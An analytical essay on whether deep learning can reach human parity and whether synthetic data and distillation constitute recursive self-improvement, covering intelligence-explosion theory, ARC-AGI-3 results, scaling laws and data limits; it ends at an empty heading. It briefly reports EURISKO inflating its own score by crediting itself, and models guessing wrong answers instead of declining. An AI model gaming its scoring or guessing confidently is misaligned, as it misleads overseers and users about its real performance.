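# Can deep learning reach near-human AI, and do synthetic data and distillation already show recursive self-improvement?

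## The two claims and the terms they use

Deep learning builds software by adjusting the numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs fit a body of examples. It produced the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. One prominent claim is that today's deep learning methods can bring AI to human parity and beyond. Human parity means performance equal to that of competent people on a stated set of tasks, and near-human AI means a system at or close to parity across most cognitive work. Many writers prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they disagree about its definition. The other claim is that AI already improves itself, because models generate training data for later models and large models are used to train smaller ones. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a process in which an AI helps make a better AI, which is in turn better at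 making the next one.

Either claim could be true without the other, but if today's methods stop short of the best human researchers, a self-improving loop might supply what they lack. In *When AI builds itself*, staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, consider this possibility. They say it is unclear whether current training methods can produce good judgement about which problems to work on, and that overcoming a stall might require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design in all current frontier models. They add that such ideas arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models now do a growing share of that work.

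But if the loop fades, deep learning has to reach near-human AI with only human data, bigger computers and human research. The computer scientist J. S. Hall also pointed out that a human-level AI could, by assumption, build another AI of the same level, but that this does not mean it could improve itself without limit.

### How developers make a current model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, most of it by human writers, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that can be changed during training, to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of these predictions, the network learns a great deal of grammar, fact and patterns of argument,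 because all of these help predict the next token. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

Fine-tuning deals with that by training the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as a request paired with a good reply. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Sometimes the score comes from a second model that has learned from people's comparisons of replies to predict which ones they will like. In other cases it comes from a verifier, meaning anything that checks the output, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key. Models can also reason at greater length before they answer, which often improves the answer. The deep-learning paradigm is the combination of pretraining, RL and longer reasoning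 at the time of use.

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, and developers can use it at every stage of training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons why developers want it: expert labels are expensive and slow to collect, and human corrections become less and less informative once a model matches the people who supervise it.

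In pretraining, models select text as well as write it. To build FineWeb-Edu, a public pretraining collection, researchers had one of Meta's Llama models grade web pages for educational value. They then trained a classifier on the grades and used it to filter the web. Yang and colleagues report that the filtering raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 12%. The grades were synthetic, although the pages came from the web. In fine-tuning, models can write both the requests and the replies. In RL, the model writes the attempts, and when a proof checker or an answer key scores them, the outside information lies mainly in the choice of problems and the score.

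In January 2025, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), that much of the purpose of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was to generate training data for its successor, o3. When o1 reached a right answer after many dead ends, developers could cut out the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version. Gwern was inferring OpenAI's practice from outside, but the mechanism is simple, and the passage is probably the best short statement of the claim that AI already contributes to its own improvement.

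Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or, where developers have access to them, the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Distillation can require relatively little data. A commenter on *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distill its R1 model into smaller models amounted to less than 0.1% of a typical pretraining set. Self-training means training a model on data it generated itself. Because there is no stronger teacher to catch up with, as there is in ordinary distillation, the improvement has to come from another source, usually a verifier.

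### One phrase for three things

*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 report by two Associated Press journalists in the Los Angeles Times, found that the leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Some count any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others count only work that AI does entirely on its own.

**Training on model output.** This is the sense of recursive self-improvement that synthetic data and distillation bear on directly. Yang and colleagues define it more strictly than most people who use it. They require autonomy, meaning that the learning loop runs without ongoing human annotation, though teachers and verifiers may take part. They also require continuity, meaning that the model's output from earlier rounds must yield stronger training signals for later ones. A single round of distillation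 doesn't meet the continuity requirement, however well the student performs.

**AI doing part of the research.** Models write code, run experiments and look for bugs while people stay in charge. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses RSI in this sense when it describes early signs of RSI "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". So does Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose reporters applied the term to Anthropic's statement that AI was contributing to faster AI research. RSI in this mild sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that for years people had used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching bugs,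 and merging what works into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, and people still set the priorities and judge the results.

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI calls this "full RSI" and says it does not yet know how to reach it safely.

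It is easy to slide from one meaning of recursive self-improvement to another, especially when a company is describing its own products. A laboratory whose engineers write code faster with a model's help may get one large speed-up but no more after that. A model that trains on its own correct proofs may become much better at proofs but no better at designing a training run. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, records the same complaint from sceptics after Anthropic's report appeared. They said that agents that carry out engineers' requests are a long way from agents that manage the whole enterprise.

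The philosopher Toby Ord defines RSI broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His definition covers everything from cases where humans do nearly all the work to cases where they do none, including those where the gains quickly fade. This breadth helps him compare kinds of growth, but almost nobody would deny that RSI in this sense has begun. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses a narrower definition, which requires the system to improve its own ability to make improvements.

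### From Good to "seed AI"

The standard source for the idea of recursive self-improvement is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, and it assumes that each design step improves the machine about as much as the last.

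EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1981, showed one way that assumption can fail. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could also write, change and grade those rules. It won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981, and again in 1982 after the organisers changed the game's rules. But Lenat found that one of EURISKO's rules had reached a near-maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever other rules found something, which did not improve the program. Zhao Zhimin retells this history in Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on RSI.

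Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "seed AI", according to LessWrong's *Seed AI* page, and used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He meant an AI designed to understand and modify itself. He thought the benefits of self-modification would begin only once the system had some general intelligence, and that true recursion would come later still. By 2008 he was arguing that a process able to improve other processes, when turned on itself, should either flatline or explode ("FOOM"), and that steady human-scale progress was very unlikely, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later repost of the essay.

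Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, described the choice with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first human-made pile to sustain a reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number would be for an AI that reinvests its intelligence in improving itself. He called the outcome "fizzle" for k below 1, "combustion" for k slightly above 1 and "explosion" for k far above 1. He offered the pile as an illustration and did not know the number for AI. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who held that the whole argument depends on whether an increase in one system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence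 of the systems it can design.

### A test for the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives three conditions for RSI in a form that suits today's models. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing more models. It must amplify itself, with each new model yielding a bigger improvement than the last. And it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break these conditions.

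They are easier to check using the ratio of successive gains, r, which is the improvement from one round of the loop divided by the improvement from the round before. If the first round adds *g* points and r stays constant, the total gain after *n* rounds is *g*(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹). When r is below 1, this total can never exceed *g*/(1 − r). The totals for a first gain of 10 points are as follows.

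| Round | Gain (total) at r = 0.5 | Gain (total) at r = 1 | Gain (total) at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (10) | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| 2 | 5 (15) | 10 (20) | 12 (22) |
| 3 | 2.5 (17.5) | 10 (30) | 14.4 (36.4) |
| 4 | 1.25 (18.75) | 10 (40) | 17.3 (53.7) |
| 10 | 0.02 (19.98) | 10 (100) | 51.6 (259.6) |

At r = 0.5, the loop gains a total of about 20 points, nearly all of them in the first four rounds, and then effectively stops. At r = 1, which Chalmers' condition amounts to, growth is steady. Above 1, it accelerates.

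Lambert's amplification condition requires r to be above 1, and his efficiency condition requires it to stay there. A loop whose r starts at 1.2 and later drops to 0.5 follows an S-curve, but its early rounds look just like an explosion. Closure determines which gains count. If developers add fresh human data or ten times the computing power between rounds, some of the improvement comes from those additions, and an estimate of r that ignores this will be too high.

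A fading loop can still matter for the claim about human parity. Suppose today's methods alone would end up 15 points short of parity on some scale. The loop with r = 0.5 would close that gap in two rounds, but it would never close a gap of 25 points.

Any measured value of r depends on the scale used, a problem that Ord treats at length. If a system gets 80% of tasks right, then 90%, 95% and 97.5%, its gains halve each time, so r is 0.5. But the average number of tasks it attempts per failure rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40. Those gains double each time, so r is 2 for the same progress. A percentage score has a ceiling, so gains on it must eventually shrink, and a falling r on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the system itself is levelling off.

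The other caution is that r describes growth per round and not per year. Ord shows that the time a round takes, which he calls the generation time, matters a great deal. With r = 1 and rounds of two years, then one year, then six months, progress accelerates on the calendar although no round adds more than the one before. Shorter rounds cannot rescue r = 0.5, since 20 points is the limit however fast they come. (Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the returns to software research exceed one. Theirs is a different ratio, between growth in software efficiency and growth in cumulative research effort.)

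A single gain from synthetic data does not establish r. If a model scores 60 before training on another model's output and 70 afterwards, the first gain is 10 points, but finding r takes at least one more round, in which the improved model produces the data, with the same scale and the same outside help. In distillation from a fixed teacher, for example, a student might rise from 60 to 80 while the teacher scores 85. If the teacher's level is the ceiling, a second round can add at most 5 points, so r is at most 0.25, and the best model in existence has not improved.

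Even a good value of r over many rounds applies only to the skill being measured. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. As the network got stronger, it played better games, and the next version learned from those. But people had fixed the rules, the score for winning and the training procedure in advance. As Zhao puts it, the system got better at board games but could not change the process that trained it.

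## Tests that compare AI systems with people

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but people don't generally treat this as evidence of near-human AI, because AlphaZero can do little else. Language models will attempt almost any task described in words, so whether they have reached human parity depends heavily on which tasks and which people are included in the comparison.

### Definitions of AGI

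OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Taken literally, this covers plumbing and nursing as well as office work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can test whether a system meets the definition, because testers would have to compare systems with people on an ever-growing set of tasks.

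In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide who wins. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They expect ordinary adults to manage four of them, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two others, writing a legal brief with no invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, need an expert. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

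Only six tasks are below that top level, so for Brundage to win the bet, a system has to do at least two of the hardest four, which very few people could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

A much lower bar is the ability to solve most problems that people can solve on paper. This standard includes exams, proofs, short programs and legal analysis, but excludes robotics, office software and projects that run for weeks. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, instead defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

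The most generous definition of AGI requires only breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived with language models. He says the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

| Standard | Comparison group | Position in late 2026 |
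|---|---|---|
| Handles an open-ended range of requests | None | Met several years ago |
| Solves most problems that people can solve on paper | Competent people in each subject | Probably met |
| Learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Ordinary adults | Met in one family of games, open elsewhere |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Working professionals | Not met |
| Does eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | From ordinary adults to Nobel laureates | Not shown; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |

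### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

These differences led to open disagreement when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept (Huxiu, 2026, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus answered that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

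Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into a turn-based game it has never seen, with no instructions and no stated goal. The system has to explore, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a cap of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 0.25 and one that takes 100 gets 0.01. Later levels count more. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a model solved 62.7% of the games.

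Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026. In March, the best frontier model scored 0.37%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and six weeks later Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Both harnesses give the model all the information it needs to play. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also keeps the model's own reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that the testers cannot read. When the history gets too long, the adapter condenses it. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used roughly half the tokens. Memory affected Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to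 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but its adapter score never fell below 96.7%.

The gap is not peculiar to OpenAI. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results from December for later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

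The adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing AI systems with people, because retained reasoning contains no hints about the games and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, addressed a similar question in an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use. This distinction matters because, with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness builders knew and 0% on one they did not. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass under it.

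With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed each level, drawn from roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. Astra therefore matched or beat ordinary adults at learning these games, but this does not show that it matches strong players. The Decoder described a harder baseline in March, the second-best of ten first-time players.

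Even so, ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed and deterministic, with fixed goals, whereas much of what people do has no fixed rules or obvious end point. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are one part of what people can do. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

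OpenAI's handling of the figures made matters worse. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that five metrics changed after launch. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, an early draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and two Stanford researchers complained of repeated runs under slightly different conditions to get the highest score. The 98.6% has an innocent explanation, since ARC Prize lists that score for Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower. But reporting the best of six settings slightly inflates a model's result.

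### Tests nearer to paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the agent's result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

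Astra, which has a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, matched the professional on about one project in five. Two equally good freelancers would each be judged at least as good as the other at least half the time, because ties count in favour of both. Parity on the index therefore starts at about 50%, so Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is closer to it than it may appear. The average doesn't show whether the failures are near misses or unusable files, which matters to a client, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely from a brief.

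Other tests cover computer use and office work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives Astra's results on three of them. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where agents complete workflows that run across several applications. Without human scores on the same tasks, these percentages are weak evidence of whether Astra matches people.

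Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not extend to every other test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science. Astra fell in the rankings on GDPval-AA v2, which tests workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than Sol on customer support and on reasoning across long documents.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, not the time the model spends working.

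Huxiu gives figures of this kind for Astra, with a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's curve is logistic, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by a constant amount *b*. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes 3.36 doublings and lowers the log-odds from ln 4, or 1.39, to 0, so *b* is about 0.41. On the same curve, 95% reliability would correspond to tasks of about five minutes. This is an extrapolation and could be badly off, but it shows why a 12-hour horizon does not make a model a substitute for someone who works a 12-hour shift.

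The measure has other limits. It uses software tasks that a program can grade, and models do best on tasks of that kind. Long tasks are expensive to collect, so estimates for them rest on few examples. The tasks also come with self-contained instructions, while an employee's hardest work often depends on information nobody wrote down.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems are now well ahead of people. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, and the model also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. No mathematician had managed to prove it in more than a century and a half, so the comparison here is with the whole field. OpenAI's models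 also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force.

Yet the same generation of models can fail at running a shop. Huxiu describes an AI-run store in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Models do better at proofs partly because proofs can be checked. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and the checker discards the failures. A shop manager who misses a rent payment can't discard that attempt and try again. gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces a similar prediction Marcus made in September, that AI would perform best where answers are verifiable and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

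### Guessing and physical work

Models also guess when they do not know. The AA-Omniscience test, run by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. At maximum effort the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in October. This wide spread among models of similar strength suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model and is not a fixed limit of deep learning. The rate does not measure knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

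None of the tests above includes physical action. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that their bet would not depend on hardware advances. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen, and Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things people find easiest, such as moving around, are often hard for computers. Leaving out physical tasks is a large gap in the evidence for anyone who uses the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because much paid work is done by hand.

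### From a score to a training method

A finished model's high score does not show what produced it. Fried reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, and that other models played a significant part in supervising its training. The larger run, the supervision by other models, or better reinforcement learning could each account for the gains. ARC Prize could isolate the harness's effect because it ran the same model twice and changed only the harness. To attribute gains to synthetic data or distillation, researchers would similarly need two training runs that differ only in that ingredient.

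Equal scores on one set of tasks don't reliably carry over to the next, even when the same designers made both. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, at 96.5% each on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. Some of that last gap may come from the harness, but nobody could have predicted it from the first two tests.

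## Theoretical arguments about what deep learning can reach

The theoretical case that deep learning can reach near-human AI starts from how steadily the loss falls as models grow. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large body of text that the model did not see in training. Loss is very predictable, while test scores often jump in ways that nobody predicted.

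### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss *L* fell as a power of the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the training compute *C*:

- *L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076
- *L* = (*D*₀ / *D*)^0.095
- *L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

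Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ are constants that depend on details such as how the developers split text into tokens. The pattern for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The exponents are small, so the returns look poor at first.

| What grows | Loss after doubling | Loss after a 100-fold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
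|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 95% of before | 70% | about 9,000-fold |
| Data | 94% | 65% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 97% | 79% | about 1,000,000-fold |

But the loss is an average per token, and small reductions add up over a passage. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives a typical 100-token passage of real text about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times more probability. A model probably learns easy things, such as grammar, early, so later reductions have to come from harder things, such as following an argument well enough to predict its next step.

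Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten, since no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore writes the law as *L* = *L*∞ + *A*·*C*^−α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains no matter how much compute is used. This remaining loss matters less than it seems to, because much of what stays unpredictable is trivia, such as the name a novelist picks for a character.

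A bigger problem is that nobody has a formula for turning loss into skill. We could know that the loss will fall by 20% and still not know whether the model will be able to run a shop. Also, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers usually measure scaling laws while keeping the architecture and training data the same, and the fitted curve may change with the architecture or the range of sizes.

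*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes two-layer Transformers trained to predict random walks on a random network of 8,000 points. Their loss fell as a power law even though the data contained no power law. The pattern therefore seems to come at least partly from the models and their training, and not from anything special about language. This makes similar curves more likely for video and other data, but it also means that a clean power law is no sign that a model is learning something deep.

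### Walls that models passed

People who think scaling is enough also rely on its record, because the formulas do not predict skill. Models have done many of the things that critics said deep learning would not do. For example, Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet's remarks from December 2024 that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%.

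In January 2026, ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that AI reasoning was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reasoned well only about what their training covered. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's low score on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous, and about two months later Astra nearly cleared the test. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the test's launch, the foundation had expected even a successful AI to need many more actions than a person.

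This record is good evidence that progress is not about to stop, but weaker evidence that current methods are enough. For o3, OpenAI added reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning rather than simply making GPT-4o larger. People still call the result deep learning when developers add new ingredients, so the claim that deep learning never hits a wall is partly true by definition. The record is also selective, because remaining limits, such as the inability to learn a job over several months, get fewer headlines than limits that were recently overcome.

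### Training in what is missing

Developers can try to train a missing ability into a model by building an environment, such as a simulated web browser or spreadsheet with tasks and automatic scoring, and running RL in it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he believes all the companies have teams producing such environments (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

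Patel thinks this practice counts against short timelines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that people do not rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. He argues that the environments are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

The dispute is about rare skills more than common ones. A developer can justify a million practice runs to teach a model Excel, because every copy of the model then has the skill. But nobody will build a training environment for the way one family firm handles its returns. Training models on specific skills could plausibly bring them to human parity on a long list of tasks, but near-human AI would also have to handle tasks that aren't on the list.

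### The limit on human text

The scaling law for data only helps developers who can find more data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates when developers will run out of public text written by people. The 2024 update puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is around 440 trillion tokens. The full simulation gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

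They judged that developers can train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without harming the model, but can gain some benefit from repeating that text a few times. These two adjustments bring the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training sets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, going from 15 trillion to 400 trillion takes just under four years, which fits their median date of 2028 for using up the stock. Their range runs from 2026 to 2032, or about a year earlier if developers use extra data to train small models that are cheap to run.

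Hiring writers would do little to relieve the shortage of training text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Text from social media and private messages would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on it would gravely violate users' privacy. OpenAI's models were reportedly already producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is probably the simplest explanation of why developers became so interested in synthetic data.

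A model's output comes from what it learned in training, so it is not obvious what new information those 36.5 trillion words contain unless something outside the model checks or selects them. Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on synthetic data mixed, with the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can verify an answer. They still thought developers would probably get past the data shortage, partly because better training methods were cutting the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

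### LeCun and the four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before leaving to found the start-up AMI, thinks that text is the wrong data, however much of it there is. In Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

LeCun supports this by comparing the bytes in a model's training text with the bytes that reach a child's brain through the eyes in four years. His figures have changed considerably. Le (2025) lists the earlier ones in *Model Distillation*, and LeCun also gave them in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*.

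| | Earlier figures | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's waking time | 16,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Visual input | 20 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Child's total | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Child's total ÷ text | 58 | 1.3 |

On the current figures, the child and the model have each taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. Most of the change from the earlier figures comes from the tenfold cut in the estimate of how much data the optic nerves carry. LeCun's point still holds to some extent, because before starting school a child takes in about as many bytes as the model's training text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read.

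Raw bytes may not measure useful information. A security camera pointed at a wall for 16,000 hours would also record 10¹⁴ bytes at 2 MB per second. Some estimates of what the optic nerves transmit are as low as 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give the child 7 to 72 trillion bytes, less than the text. Text is redundant too, but much less so than video. People blind from birth learn to reason and speak as well as anyone else, though they do have touch and hearing.

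LeCun replies that learning systems need redundancy, because a network that learns by predicting one part of its input from another can learn nothing from pure noise, where no part predicts any other. This is right, but it also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. The comparison shows that text carries data at a low rate, but not that it carries too little to learn from.

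The argument is also weaker for models that train on images. Villalobos and colleagues note that GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, already trained on images as well as text. They estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, more than twice the indexed web's text. But they did not think that images and video would be enough to prevent a shortage.

LeCun also objects to how current models learn. A system that predicts every pixel of the next video frame has to predict how each leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and useless. In his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), the network first compresses the input into an abstract representation and then predicts the representation of the missing part, so it can ignore the leaves. The aim is a world model, a system that can predict how an action will change its surroundings and so plan before it acts.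 *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. This is promising for robotics, where current systems are weak, but nobody has shown that JEPA does better than language models at reasoning or office work.

### Chollet on skill and intelligence

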